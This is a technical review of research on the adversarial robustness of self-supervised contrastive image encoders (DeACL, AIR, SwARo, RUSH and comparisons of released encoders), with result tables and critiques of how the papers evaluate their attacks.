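Contrastive learning works best with strong augmentation and little weight decay (a penalty that keeps a network's weights small), while adversarial training works best with mild augmentation and more weight decay. A method that does both at once has to compromise. *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) avoids the compromise with DeACL, which separates the two tasks.

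In the first stage they train an ordinary SimCLR encoder, $f_1$, and freeze it. In the second, a new encoder, $f_2$, learns to reproduce the representations from $f_1$ while resisting attacks. If $\cos$ is cosine similarity, the second-stage loss for an image is

$$-\cos\big(f_2(x),f_1(x)\big)-\lambda\cos\big(f_2(x^{\mathrm{adv}}),f_2(x)\big),\qquad \lambda=2.$$

The attack chooses $x^{\mathrm{adv}}$ to move $f_2(x^{\mathrm{adv}})$ as far as possible from the target $f_1(x)$. As in TRADES, the first term rewards good representations of clean images and the second rewards stability.

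The weight $\lambda$ makes the trade-off explicit. Suppose $f_2$ copies the ordinary encoder perfectly, but an attack lowers the similarity in the second term to 0, so the loss is −1. Another encoder has a similarity of only 0.8 to the targets, but its similarity in the second term is 0.9 under attack, so its loss is −2.6. Minimizing the loss therefore favors the second encoder, even though it matches the ordinary encoder less closely.

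Changes to the second stage show how much the settings matter. All results are for CIFAR-10, with a clean linear probe and AutoAttack.

| Change to the second stage | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (DeACL) | 80.17 | 45.31 |
| Weight decay typical of RoCL and ACL | 81.88 | 34.77 |
| Strong augmentation of clean images only | 74.85 | 34.47 |
| Strong augmentation of attacked images only | 79.93 | 7.62 |
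| Strong augmentation of both | 48.12 | 6.93 |
| Added contrastive term with negatives | 72.19 | 34.18 |

Adding negatives lowered clean accuracy by eight points and robust accuracy by eleven. Once an ordinary encoder supplies the targets, the robust encoder no longer needs negatives to keep the representations of different images apart, and the contrastive term interferes with training. The weight-decay result looks more like a trade-off, since the smaller weight decay raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered robust accuracy by 10.5.

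DeACL beat ACL by 2.3 points in clean accuracy and 6.2 in robust accuracy, and took 0.45 GPU-days to train instead of 2.65. On CIFAR-100 it reached 52.79% clean and 20.34% robust accuracy, ahead of RoCL, ACL and AdvCL on both measures. On CIFAR-10, AdvCL was slightly more accurate than DeACL on clean images. DeACL's lead over ACL in robust accuracy shrank after adversarial full fine-tuning, when DeACL reached 83.95% clean and 50.39% robust accuracy, compared with 82.19% and 49.27% for ACL.

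Replacing the SimCLR teacher with VICReg, which learns from positive pairs without negatives, raised clean accuracy to 82.10% but lowered robust accuracy to 43.65%. With MoCo v2, both were slightly higher than with SimCLR. The main comparisons of Zhang and colleagues include only robust models, so they do not show how much clean accuracy is lost in the second stage. The stage-one encoder would be a good baseline for measuring that loss, because it has the same architecture as the robust encoder and learns from the same images.

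DeACL, AdvCL and Luo and colleagues' DynACL all weaken or remove the augmentation of attacked images. Part of their improvement over ACL probably comes from this shared change, so combining the methods would give less than the sum of their separate gains.

### Penalising dependence on style

Xu and colleagues suspected that robust encoders retain too much irrelevant detail. They assumed that an image combines content with style, that augmentation changes only the style, and that labels depend only on the content. They therefore added a penalty, called adversarial invariant regularization (AIR), for encoders whose response to an attack depends on the augmentation.

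Let $x^i$ be a view of image $x$ under augmentation $i$, and $\tilde{x}^i$ its attacked version. The method computes

$$q_i(x)=\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(x,\tilde{x}^i)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\mathrm{sim}(x_k,\tilde{x}_k^i)/\tau}}\cdot\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(\tilde{x}^i,x^i)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\mathrm{sim}(\tilde{x}_k^i,x_k^i)/\tau}},$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ compares the encoded images and the sums run over the batch. The first factor is high when the attacked view stays closer to its original than other attacked views do to theirs. The second does the same for the attacked view and its clean counterpart. The penalty is $\sum_x q_i(x)\log\frac{q_i(x)}{q_j(x)}$, which is zero when augmentations $i$ and $j$ give every image the same score. A second penalty applies the same idea without an attack.

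The assumption about labels holds for recognising most objects but fails for tasks that depend on colour.

In Xu and colleagues' most prominent result, adding AIR to DynACL raised clean accuracy on STL-10 from 69.59% to 72.30% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.49% to 47.66%. The next table compares encoders with and without the penalties, again with a clean linear probe.

| Dataset and method | Without AIR | With AIR |
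|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ACL | 78.27 / 37.39 | 80.03 / 38.89 |
| CIFAR-10, DynACL | 75.39 / 45.05 | 78.08 / 45.17 |
| CIFAR-100, ACL | 45.70 / 15.78 | 49.75 / 16.14 |
| CIFAR-100, DynACL | 45.67 / 19.31 | 46.84 / 20.45 |
| STL-10, DynACL | 69.59 / 46.49 | 72.30 / 47.66 |

Xu and colleagues report margins of about 0.1 points, but they repeated only the classifier training. Two separately trained encoders could differ by more.

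AIR's 2.7-point gain over DynACL on CIFAR-10 is measured against a baseline without the momentum encoder, which Luo and colleagues had found to recover some clean accuracy. Their full DynACL reached 77.41%, and AIR's advantage over it is 0.7 points. On STL-10 the baseline closely matches the original figure, so the improvement there is more convincing.

Tests with different penalty weights suggest that the adversarial penalty accounts for most of the improvement. Adding only this penalty to ACL gave 79.96% clean and 38.70% robust accuracy, almost the same as adding both penalties. Adding only the penalty that uses no attack gave 78.97% clean and 37.51% robust accuracy.

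AIR still helped after DynACL was trained further on cluster labels to produce DynACL++. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 79.81% to 81.80% and robust accuracy from 46.46% to 46.99%. For DynACL without this extra training, AIR added only 0.3 points of clean accuracy and 0.1 points of robust accuracy after adversarial full fine-tuning.

Xu and colleagues also ran one of the few tests on larger photographs. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with images 256 pixels wide, AIR raised DynACL's clean accuracy from 79.41% to 80.61% and its robust accuracy from 57.15% to 58.34%. The gain therefore does not depend on tiny images, although a single easy dataset is limited evidence.

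### Aiming attacks at other clusters

RoCL's attack uses no labels, so it may only move the representation of one dog towards that of another dog. Wahed, Tabassum and Lourentzou (2022), in *Adversarial Contrastive Learning by Permuting Cluster Assignments*, use clusters to give the attack a better direction. Their method, SwARo, pairs each image in a batch with a randomly chosen one. The perturbation moves the first image's representation towards the second's if the two belong to different clusters, and away from it if they belong to the same cluster. The encoder then learns to match the attacked image with a clean view of the same image.

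On CIFAR-10, SwARo had 87.38% clean accuracy, compared with 91.25% for SimCLR and 83.71% for RoCL. Its robust accuracy under PGD was 37.33%, about three points below RoCL's. Wahed and colleagues then mixed the two kinds of attack, applying SwARo's to each training batch with probability $p$ and RoCL's otherwise.

| $p$ | Clean accuracy (%) | Budget 8/255 (%) | Euclidean length 0.25 (%) | Euclidean length 0.5 (%) |
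|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 84.11 | 39.58 | 73.80 | 72.51 |
| 0.50 | 85.78 | 38.37 | 68.78 | 67.76 |
| 0.75 | 87.38 | 37.33 | 59.69 | 59.10 |
| 0.90 | 89.13 | 35.95 | 42.02 | 47.86 |

Raising the probability $p$ from 0.10 to 0.90 increased clean accuracy by five points. It lowered robust accuracy by 3.6 points for perturbations of size 8/255 and by almost 25 points for perturbations with a Euclidean length of 0.5. Changing $p$ therefore mostly trades one kind of accuracy for the other, and testing with only one kind of perturbation can understate the loss of robustness.

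At $p = 0.90$, clean accuracy was only 2.1 points below SimCLR's and measured robust accuracy was 35.95%, which would be a remarkable result if the robust accuracy were reliable. But for the same encoder, measured robust accuracy rose from 42.02% to 47.86% when the maximum Euclidean length of the perturbation doubled. True robust accuracy cannot rise, because an attacker with the larger limit can still use every perturbation allowed under the smaller one. PGD therefore missed perturbations it should have found, and the 35.95% may be too high for the same reason. Wahed and colleagues tried several other attacks but not AutoAttack.

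RoCL had also done better under PGD when Kim and colleagues used mean squared error in its attack. That version reached 88.35% clean and 40.12% robust accuracy, both higher than SwARo's at $p = 0.75$, so the cluster targets may not be what preserved clean accuracy.

### Random noise instead of adversarial training

*RUSH* (Pang, Liu and Zhou, 2022) reports 87.9% clean accuracy and 77.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. It relies on randomized smoothing, which adds different random noise to each of many copies of an image, classifies the copies and chooses the most common label. A small perturbation has little effect on a copy that already contains much larger noise.

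RUSH trains a SimCLR encoder with noise added to one of the two views, then trains a linear classifier on noisy images. The noise changes each colour value by up to 0.3 on a 0–1 scale, almost ten times the attacker's limit of 8/255. At test time, RUSH classifies 64 noisy copies of each image and takes a vote.

Pang and colleagues describe the loss of clean accuracy as very limited. Their ordinary SimCLR encoder reached 92.6%, so the loss was 4.7 points. That baseline is better than most in this literature because it comes from the same team and uses the same architecture.

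The robust accuracy is much less secure. The attacker in these tests knows the network and the defence. Since the noise changes at every step, the attack averages its gradient over 64 noisy copies, and Pang and colleagues adapted both PGD and AutoAttack in this way. An attack that ignored the noise left accuracy at 86.2%, so some adaptation was necessary. Several of their results suggest that it was not enough:

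- AutoAttack left accuracy at 79.5%, higher than the 77.8% under PGD, although it is normally the stronger test.
- Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 80 increased accuracy from 67.5% to 69.7% at a budget of 16/255. Pang and colleagues explain that extra steps stop helping once the perturbation reaches its limit. That would account for a plateau, but not for a rise.
- With noise of up to 0.7, clean accuracy was 85.5% and robust accuracy 85.0%, so the attack had almost no effect.
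- Adversarial examples made against an ACL classifier reduced RUSH's accuracy to 62.3%. The attack designed for RUSH left it at 79.9% in the same set of tests.

The last result is the most damaging. An attacker who knows everything about RUSH could use the images made against ACL, so RUSH's robust accuracy is at most about 62%. Pang and colleagues state that every method did worst against its own attack, but their figures show the opposite for RUSH. An accuracy of 62% would still be far above that of the other encoders in this section, but images made for a different network are a weak test, and a better attack on RUSH itself could lower the figure much further. The attack on RUSH itself may have failed because a gradient averaged over 64 very noisy copies still points in a largely random direction.

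Pang and colleagues also argue that contrastive learning is naturally robust because it gives similar inputs similar representations, but they confuse average distance with worst-case distance. Their ordinary SimCLR encoder had 0.0% accuracy under PGD, which is hard to reconcile with natural robustness.

Their experiments are better evidence about random noise. With smoothing only in the classifier and the vote, the ordinary SimCLR encoder kept 87.2% clean accuracy, while an encoder pre-trained with labels fell from 87.6% to 65.4%. Contrastive pre-training thus made the encoder much more tolerant of average noise, with a loss of about five percentage points of accuracy.

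### The loss that remains

The table collects the main results, with an ordinary encoder wherever the same paper reports one. All attacks have a budget of 8/255.

| Method | Dataset | Layers | Protocol | Attack | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | Ordinary encoder, clean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvCL | CIFAR-10 | 18 | Clean probe | AutoAttack | 80.85 | 42.57 | – |
| AdvCL with asymmetric loss | CIFAR-10 | 18 | Clean probe | AutoAttack | 83.18 | 42.68 | – |
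| DeACL | CIFAR-10 | 18 | Clean probe | AutoAttack | 80.17 | 45.31 | – |
| DeACL | CIFAR-10 | 18 | Adversarial full fine-tuning | AutoAttack | 83.95 | 50.39 | – |
| DynACL++ with AIR | CIFAR-10 | 18 | Clean probe | AutoAttack | 81.80 | 46.99 | – |
| DynACL with AIR | CIFAR-10 | 50 | Clean probe | AutoAttack | 81.27 | 47.82 | – |
| SwARo | CIFAR-10 | 18 | Clean probe | PGD | 87.38 | 37.33 | 91.25 |
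| RUSH | CIFAR-10 | 18 | Noisy probe and vote | Adapted PGD | 87.9 | 77.8 (at most about 62) | 92.6 |
| DeACL | CIFAR-100 | 18 | Clean probe | AutoAttack | 52.79 | 20.34 | – |
| DynACL++ with AIR | CIFAR-100 | 18 | Clean probe | AutoAttack | 53.93 | 20.61 | – |
| DynACL with AIR | STL-10 | 18 | Clean probe | AutoAttack | 72.30 | 47.66 | – |

Only two of the methods are compared with an ordinary encoder, and those two were tested with the least reliable attacks. Wahed and colleagues also copied SwARo's baseline from Kim and colleagues instead of measuring it again.

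The other methods have to be compared with ordinary encoders from different papers. On CIFAR-10, the clean accuracy of ordinary 18-layer encoders ranges from 88.15% (Luo and colleagues) to 92.6% (Pang and colleagues). DynACL++ with AIR therefore loses 6 to 11 points, DeACL 8 to 12, and AdvCL with the asymmetric loss 5 to 9. This version of AdvCL is also the least robust of the three. On CIFAR-100, the clean accuracy of DynACL++ with AIR is 12 points below that of Luo and colleagues' ordinary encoder.

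Between 2020 and 2023, robustness improved more than clean accuracy. From ACL to DynACL++ with AIR, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack rose by about eight to ten points and clean accuracy by about two to four, depending on which paper's measurement of ACL is used.

Labels may help to close the remaining gap with ordinary training. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) uses them in a contrastive form of adversarial training whose loss brings together images of the same class, not just views of the same image. It reports clean accuracy 1.86 points below ordinary supervised training on CIFAR-10 and 8.91 points below it on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 gap is much smaller than the drops in accuracy described above, but the method uses class labels throughout training. The CIFAR-100 result shows that labels alone do not eliminate the gap when there are many classes.

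## Comparisons of finished encoders across tasks and perturbations

Researchers can download released encoders and measure the clean and robust accuracy of each, instead of training a matched pair. These comparisons cover larger photographs and more tasks than most training experiments. But released encoders usually differ in data, architecture, augmentation and length of training, so a relationship between accuracy and robustness across them doesn't show that one causes the other.

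Whether more accurate models are more or less robust depends on which models are compared. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025), the less accurate models are more robust. An ordinary image classifier has the highest clean accuracy, 97.88%, but drops to almost zero under most attacks. Classifiers built on an image-generating network reach only 71–82% clean accuracy, but one of them keeps 56% under AutoAttack. The opposite holds among the 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers that Bunzel (2026) collected in *VanillaBench*. The ten most robust average 93.65% clean accuracy, about six points above the average for the whole group. Larger networks and more training data may explain both their robustness and their accuracy, in which case adversarial training could still have lowered the clean accuracy of every one of them.

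Bunzel also measured how much the choice of baseline matters. On CIFAR-10, robust classifiers average 12.0 points less clean accuracy than the best ordinary classifier, but only 7.6 points less than ordinary classifiers with the same or a similar architecture. Matching architectures in this way reduces the gap from 29.5 to 17.5 points on CIFAR-100 and from 17.9 to 8.5 on ImageNet. Differences in architecture therefore account for roughly a third to a half of the apparent gap. The remainder may still include differences in data and training. *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* (2026) found a consistent difference between ordinary encoders and four kinds of robust encoder, but similarly notes that its comparison of released models is not a matched training experiment.

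### Accuracy and robustness among released encoders

The broadest comparison of encoders trained without labels is by Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*. They tested seven such encoders and one trained with labels, all 50-layer networks pre-trained on ImageNet without adversarial training. SimCLR and MoCo v3 use a contrastive loss with negatives. The other five encoders trained without labels also learn to match views of an image, but they use other methods to keep all representations from becoming identical, such as clustering (SwAV) or training one copy of the network to predict another's output (BYOL and DINO).

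The encoders were attacked both with a separate perturbation for each image and with universal perturbations, where one pattern must work on the whole dataset. The table gives each frozen encoder's clean score, followed by its average score under attack. For segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, the score is the percentage overlap between predicted and true regions.

| Encoder | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on other datasets | Segmentation |
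|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 76.1 / 34.5 | 74.6 / 31.2 | 74.2 / 16.5 |
| DINO | 75.3 / 34.2 | 80.7 / 35.6 | 77.0 / 18.9 |
| SwAV | 75.3 / 32.6 | 79.2 / 32.4 | 76.5 / 19.2 |
| BYOL | 74.6 / 38.9 | 78.7 / 36.6 | 76.7 / 19.0 |
| MoCo v3 | 74.6 / 40.5 | 80.5 / 40.3 | 76.2 / 19.9 |
| VICReg | 71.3 / 37.0 | 79.9 / 37.7 | 77.9 / 20.5 |
| Barlow Twins | 71.2 / 36.5 | 80.3 / 37.8 | 76.9 / 20.5 |
| SimCLR | 68.9 / 32.1 | 73.1 / 33.0 | 75.6 / 19.3 |

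On ImageNet, clean and attacked accuracy are only weakly correlated across encoders (0.17), and the correlation becomes −0.29 if SimCLR is left out. On the other datasets the correlation is 0.71, so encoders that do well on clean images also tend to do well under attack. With eight encoders, neither pattern is strong evidence of a general rule.

Çağatan and colleagues conclude that encoders trained without labels are generally more robust than the supervised one. Their figures support this on every dataset except ImageNet, where three of the seven have lower accuracy under attack than the supervised encoder. In object detection and segmentation, every encoder loses at least about three-quarters of its score, and the training method matters much less.

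The conclusion also depends on the attack. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, Çağatan and colleagues used FGSM, which perturbs an image in a single gradient step. With a linear probe, the supervised encoder kept 42.8% accuracy, the highest of the eight encoders. After ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network, SwAV rose from last place (19.4%) to first (79.9%). Some of that improvement may be because single-step attacks are weak.

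Comparisons within one method give better evidence than comparisons between methods. Longer training of SwAV and MoCo v3 raised both clean accuracy and accuracy under universal perturbations, the latter from 33% to 40% for SwAV and from 41% to 48% for MoCo v3. Accuracy under image-specific attacks rose by only about one percentage point. Clean accuracy can therefore improve in ordinary training without a loss of robustness. Changing the architecture had no consistent effect. Replacing the 50-layer network with a large vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, reduced DINO's relative loss of accuracy under attack from 55% to 42% but increased MoCo v3's from 46% to 51%.

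### Why contrastive encoders might be more sensitive

Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022) reached the opposite conclusion in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*. They trained their own 50-layer networks for 1,000 epochs each, with almost the same augmentations, and averaged five runs. On CIFAR-10, the contrastive encoder had 92.7% clean accuracy and 13.7% accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 1/255. Ordinary supervised training gave 95.4% and 18.6%. Supervised contrastive training, which uses labels to treat all images of a class as positives, gave 95.5% and 24.3%. The contrastive encoder trained without labels was therefore both the least accurate and the least robust, although all of these networks would fail completely at the usual budget of 8/255.

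Gupta and colleagues attribute the difference to how contrastive training treats images of the same class. The loss uses no labels, so it pushes two photographs of dogs apart just as it pushes a dog away from a lorry. With many negatives, this tends to spread the images evenly over the sphere of possible representations. If two classes were spread evenly around a circle, each would fill half of it, and some images would lie right at the boundary. Supervised training could instead gather the classes at opposite points, a quarter of a circle from the boundary. They found that the average distance between classes was 1.98 times the average distance within them for the supervised contrastive encoder, but only 1.19 times for the unsupervised one.

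This argument is incomplete because distance in the representation differs from distance in pixels. If an image's representation is a distance $m$ from the boundary and moves by at most $L$ per unit of change in the pixels, an attacker needs a perturbation of at least $m/L$ to move it across. An encoder with small gaps between classes can still be robust if $L$ is small enough.

Gupta and colleagues tested their explanation by changing the training. Their method stops treating two images as negatives once the images' representations are similar enough, and gradually lowers the required similarity from 0.99 to 0.7 as the encoder improves. The table compares it with two earlier methods, FNC and IFND, that also remove negatives likely to be of the same class.

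| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack, 1/255 (%) | AutoAttack, 2/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 92.7 | 13.7 | 4.3 |
| SimCLR with FNC | 94.9 | 14.7 | 6.6 |
| SimCLR with IFND | 95.1 | 15.1 | 7.1 |
| SimCLR with the new method | 93.5 | 19.3 | 8.7 |
| Supervised contrastive | 95.5 | 24.3 | 11.5 |

The new method closed about half of the robustness gap at 1/255 and slightly raised clean accuracy. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of released encoders, because the change in training was deliberate. But FNC and IFND raised clean accuracy more and robustness much less, so the effect of removing same-class negatives on robustness depends partly on how a method removes them.

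The same change improved adversarial contrastive training, raising RoCL's clean accuracy from 86.0% to 87.9% and its accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 40.8% to 43.1%. This narrowed RoCL's gap to the ordinary encoder's clean accuracy of 92.7% from 6.7 points to 4.8. Some of RoCL's loss of clean accuracy may therefore come from pushing images of the same class apart, which robustness does not require.

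Çağatan and colleagues dispute the explanation. MoCo v3 uses negatives, yet it was the most robust encoder in their ImageNet tests. They also measured distances between and within classes on CIFAR-10 and found no meaningful correlation with robustness. But their encoders differ in many other ways, which could hide a real effect of class separation.

Part of the disagreement comes from how each team measures robustness. Çağatan and colleagues found that SimCLR's accuracy under attack on ImageNet was 2.4 points below the supervised encoder's. Gupta and colleagues found a much larger gap in the same direction using AutoAttack at 0.25/255, with accuracies of 4.41% for SimCLR and 16.16% for the supervised encoder. But in Çağatan and colleagues' results, SimCLR started from a lower clean accuracy and lost 53% of it, while the supervised encoder lost 55%. SimCLR was therefore less robust by accuracy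 under attack but more robust by the share of clean accuracy lost.

Their results for video avoid this problem. On UCF101, a dataset of human action clips, a contrastive encoder called CVRL and a supervised network had almost the same clean accuracy, 60.2% and 59.4%. Under AutoAttack at 1/255, accuracy fell to 3.7% for CVRL and 12.6% for the supervised network. Another contrastive encoder, TCLR, was 16 percentage points more accurate than the supervised network on clean clips, but its accuracy fell to 4.0% under attack.

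### Robust encoders on other tasks

A robust encoder is most useful if its robustness carries over to tasks it was not trained for. Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*. They took a DINO encoder, a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet, and fine-tuned a copy with DeACL, using the original as the teacher. For each task, they then trained a separate linear layer on each frozen encoder. Because the robust encoder started as a copy of the ordinary one, this comparison is much closer to a controlled experiment than most tests of released encoders.

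The comparison uses two kinds of attack, each with a budget of 8/255. The embedding attack moves the representation as far as possible and ignores the task. The task attack uses PGD to increase the error of the final output. In the table, higher is better for classification accuracy and for segmentation overlap (on a scale from 0 to 1). Lower is better for depth error, which is the error in the model's estimates of the distance to each part of a scene.

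| Task and dataset | Clean, DINO | Clean, DeACL | Embedding attack, DINO | Embedding attack, DeACL | Task attack, DINO | Task attack, DeACL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, CIFAR-10 | 94% | 91% | 1% | 73% | 0% | 2% |
| Classification, CIFAR-100 | 76% | 72% | 0% | 55% | 0% | 3% |
| Classification, STL-10 | 98% | 97% | 0% | 83% | 0% | 23% |
| Segmentation, ADE20k | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
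| Segmentation, CityScapes | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Segmentation, PASCAL VOC | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Depth error, NYU-Depth | 0.61 | 0.68 | 1.28 | 0.92 | 1.79 | 1.71 |

The loss on clean images was one to four points in classification accuracy. It was larger in relative terms on other tasks, with segmentation scores falling by 9–20% and depth error rising by 11%. Classification accuracy alone can therefore understate the loss on tasks that need detail from every part of the image.

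Robustness to the embedding attack carried over to every task, but there was almost no robustness to task attacks except on STL-10, whose images come from ImageNet. An encoder can resist one attack and fail against the other because the linear layer's output depends more on some directions of the representation than on others. The embedding attack may cause a large shift that barely affects this output, while the task attack is optimized to find a smaller shift in a direction that changes the prediction.

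DeACL's developers reported 45.31% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a task attack, compared with 2% under PGD in the table. Kowalczuk and colleagues think the difference arose because they fine-tuned their encoder on ImageNet and tested it on other datasets. The result for STL-10 supports this. But they also fine-tuned with a perturbation budget of 4/255 and attacked with 8/255, so the table may understate how well robustness transfers at the training budget.

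In *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023) found the same gap between attacks without changing datasets. They trained a contrastive encoder adversarially on CIFAR-10 and added a linear classifier trained on clean images. With perturbations of up to 8/255, accuracy was 65.88% when the attack targeted only the encoder and 11.91% when it targeted the encoder and linear classifier together. Robustness to embedding attacks can therefore fail to protect a task even when the dataset stays the same.

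They also trained networks with supervised contrastive and ordinary supervised learning, so the drops in clean accuracy can be compared directly. They measured robust accuracy using PGD attacks at 8/255 against the whole classifier.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy, ordinary → adversarial (%) | CIFAR-100, clean accuracy, ordinary → adversarial (%) | CIFAR-100, robust accuracy after adversarial training (%) |
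|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 84.27 → 70.13 | 60.28 → 47.58 | 7.83 |
| Supervised contrastive | 93.56 → 80.22 | 73.38 → 51.80 | 17.11 |
| Supervised | 91.73 → 76.33 | 69.56 → 47.40 | 14.80 |

On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy fell by 12.7 points for the contrastive encoder and 22.2 for the supervised network, leaving the two almost equal. As with RoCL, the contrastive encoder's smaller drop mainly reflects its lower starting accuracy. It was also only about half as robust as the supervised network. After 200 epochs of training, these encoders were less accurate than those in most other studies, so the size of the drops may not apply to better-trained encoders.

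### What adversarial training changes inside the network

Ghofrani and colleagues then compared each layer's representations of clean and attacked images. They used centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which is 0 when two sets of representations have nothing in common and 1 when they have the same structure. In its linear form, for matrices $X$ and $Y$ with one row per image and each column centred on zero,

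$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

In networks without adversarial training, the representations of clean and attacked images became less alike towards the final layers, whatever the training method. Adversarial training made these representations much more alike, and also made the three kinds of network more similar to one another. In the contrastive encoder, similarity between clean and attacked images still dipped in the middle layers. Full adversarial fine-tuning with labels reduced the dip and greatly improved both clean and robust accuracy, making this network outperform the other two. The same fine-tuning made little difference to the supervised contrastive network, which had already used labels in pre-training. This suggests that the contrastive encoder benefited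 mainly from the labels, though fine-tuning also gave it more adversarial training.

Ghofrani and colleagues conclude that greater similarity between clean and attacked representations improves robustness, especially near the end of the network. Training with larger perturbations increased similarity in those layers. But larger training perturbations could improve robustness and similarity separately, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of similarity. CKA is also an incomplete measure of stability. If an attack rotated all the representations together, CKA would still be 1, even though a linear classifier trained on the clean representations could fail on every image.

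### Noise, blur and other common corruptions

Changes that involve no attacker, such as camera noise, motion blur or fog, also make photographs harder to classify. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines corruption robustness as average performance over such changes, rather than worst-case performance. Its ImageNet-C dataset applies 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity.

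Clean accuracy and accuracy on corrupted images often rise together. Zhong, Tang and colleagues (2022) report an example in *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?*. They tested released vision transformers on CIFAR-10 images after changing the brightness curve, shuffling patches of each image, or shuffling the pixels within patches. The table averages their results over six such distortions.

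| Encoder | Clean accuracy (%) | Average accuracy on distorted images (%) | Average relative loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 96.68 | 76.5 | 20.9 |
| MoCo v3 | 96.16 | 74.1 | 22.9 |
| DeiT (supervised) | 95.37 | 71.5 | 25.0 |
| ViT (supervised) | 94.23 | 63.8 | 32.3 |
| MAE (fills in missing patches) | 77.06 | 61.6 | 20.0 |

The encoders rank in the same order in the first two columns. On CIFAR-100, only the two supervised encoders swap places. MAE is the most robust by relative loss, although it classifies the fewest distorted images correctly. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) measures both the error on corrupted images and how much corruption increases the error. A more accurate encoder can have a lower error on corrupted images even if corruption increases its error just as much.

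Zhong and colleagues found that contrastive encoders usually lost less accuracy than supervised ones when the distortions affected a downstream task. They count methods without negatives, such as DINO and BYOL, as contrastive. Among 50-layer networks, the contrastive encoders lost an average of 33–37% of their accuracy across five datasets, compared with 40–41% for the supervised ones.

The result reversed when they distorted the pre-training images. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, brightness changes, patch shuffling and pixel shuffling lowered MoCo v2's accuracy by an average of 28.0%. The supervised network's individual results give an average drop of 11.0%, though the paper reports 6.65%. Contrastive training was again more robust when they changed the composition of the dataset. Replacing CIFAR-10 with computer-generated images lowered MoCo v2's accuracy by an average of 0.9% and the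 supervised network's by 7.7%.

Zhong and colleagues found that patch shuffling hurt the contrastive encoder mainly because it interfered with the augmentation. Shuffling an image's patches before randomly cropping it gives each crop a different, meaningless layout. When they cropped first and shuffled afterwards, MoCo's loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 17.1% to 6.0% for one type of shuffling and from 27.8% to 5.4% for another, about as small as the supervised network's.

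They also tested whether spreading representations more evenly helps. Adding a small loss term that encourages even spreading to supervised training left clean accuracy at 94.2% but raised accuracy on images with shuffled patches from 39.7% to 44.3%. A term that discourages even spreading raised clean accuracy to 94.6% and lowered accuracy on the shuffled images to 37.9%. Gupta and colleagues attribute sensitivity to attacks to even spreading, so the same property may help with large distortions and reduce robustness to small adversarial ones. No experiment here tested both kinds of distortion on the same networks.

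Other results are less favourable to contrastive encoders. On the mildest ImageNet-C corruptions, Gupta and colleagues found that SimCLR's relative loss of accuracy was on average a third larger than the supervised network's, while BYOL's was about the same as the supervised network's. SimCLR did well on changes in brightness and contrast, which its augmentations include. *Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* (2025) gave SimCLR and a supervised network the same augmentations on CIFAR-10 and found that SimCLR deteriorated faster as corruption worsened. Its accuracy fell from about 80% to 40% for some types of corruption, while the supervised network stayed fairly stable under fog and frost. Contrastive training therefore doesn't protect against common corruptions in general, and its effect depends on which corruptions resemble the augmentations.

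Adversarial training does not reliably protect against image corruptions either. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that standard adversarial training can greatly reduce accuracy on corrupted ImageNet photographs, especially those with fog or altered contrast, although it notes that earlier studies found improvements on smaller images. In *Joint rotational invariance and adversarial training of a dual-stream Transformer* (2022), an adversarially trained vision transformer was also less robust to ImageNet-C corruptions than its developers had expected. An encoder that is stable when each pixel changes by at most 8/255 can still misclassify a foggy photograph, because fog changes most pixels by far more than that.

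## Robust fine-tuning of image-text encoders

CLIP and similar image-text encoders can classify food, cars, pets and satellite photographs zero-shot, so changing the encoder affects accuracy on many tasks. In comparisons published in 2026, training CLIP to resist changes of 1/255 per colour value lowered its average clean accuracy by 2 to 13 points. Part of this loss comes from fine-tuning on a narrow set of images and would occur even without attacks. The part caused by the attacks depends on the training method and grows quickly with the perturbation budget.

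### How CLIP learns and classifies

Radford and colleagues introduced CLIP in 2021. It has an image encoder $f$ and a text encoder $g$, which produce vectors of the same length, and it learned from more than 400 million images with text from the web. If $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between image $i$ and text $j$ in a batch of $N$ pairs, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right].$$

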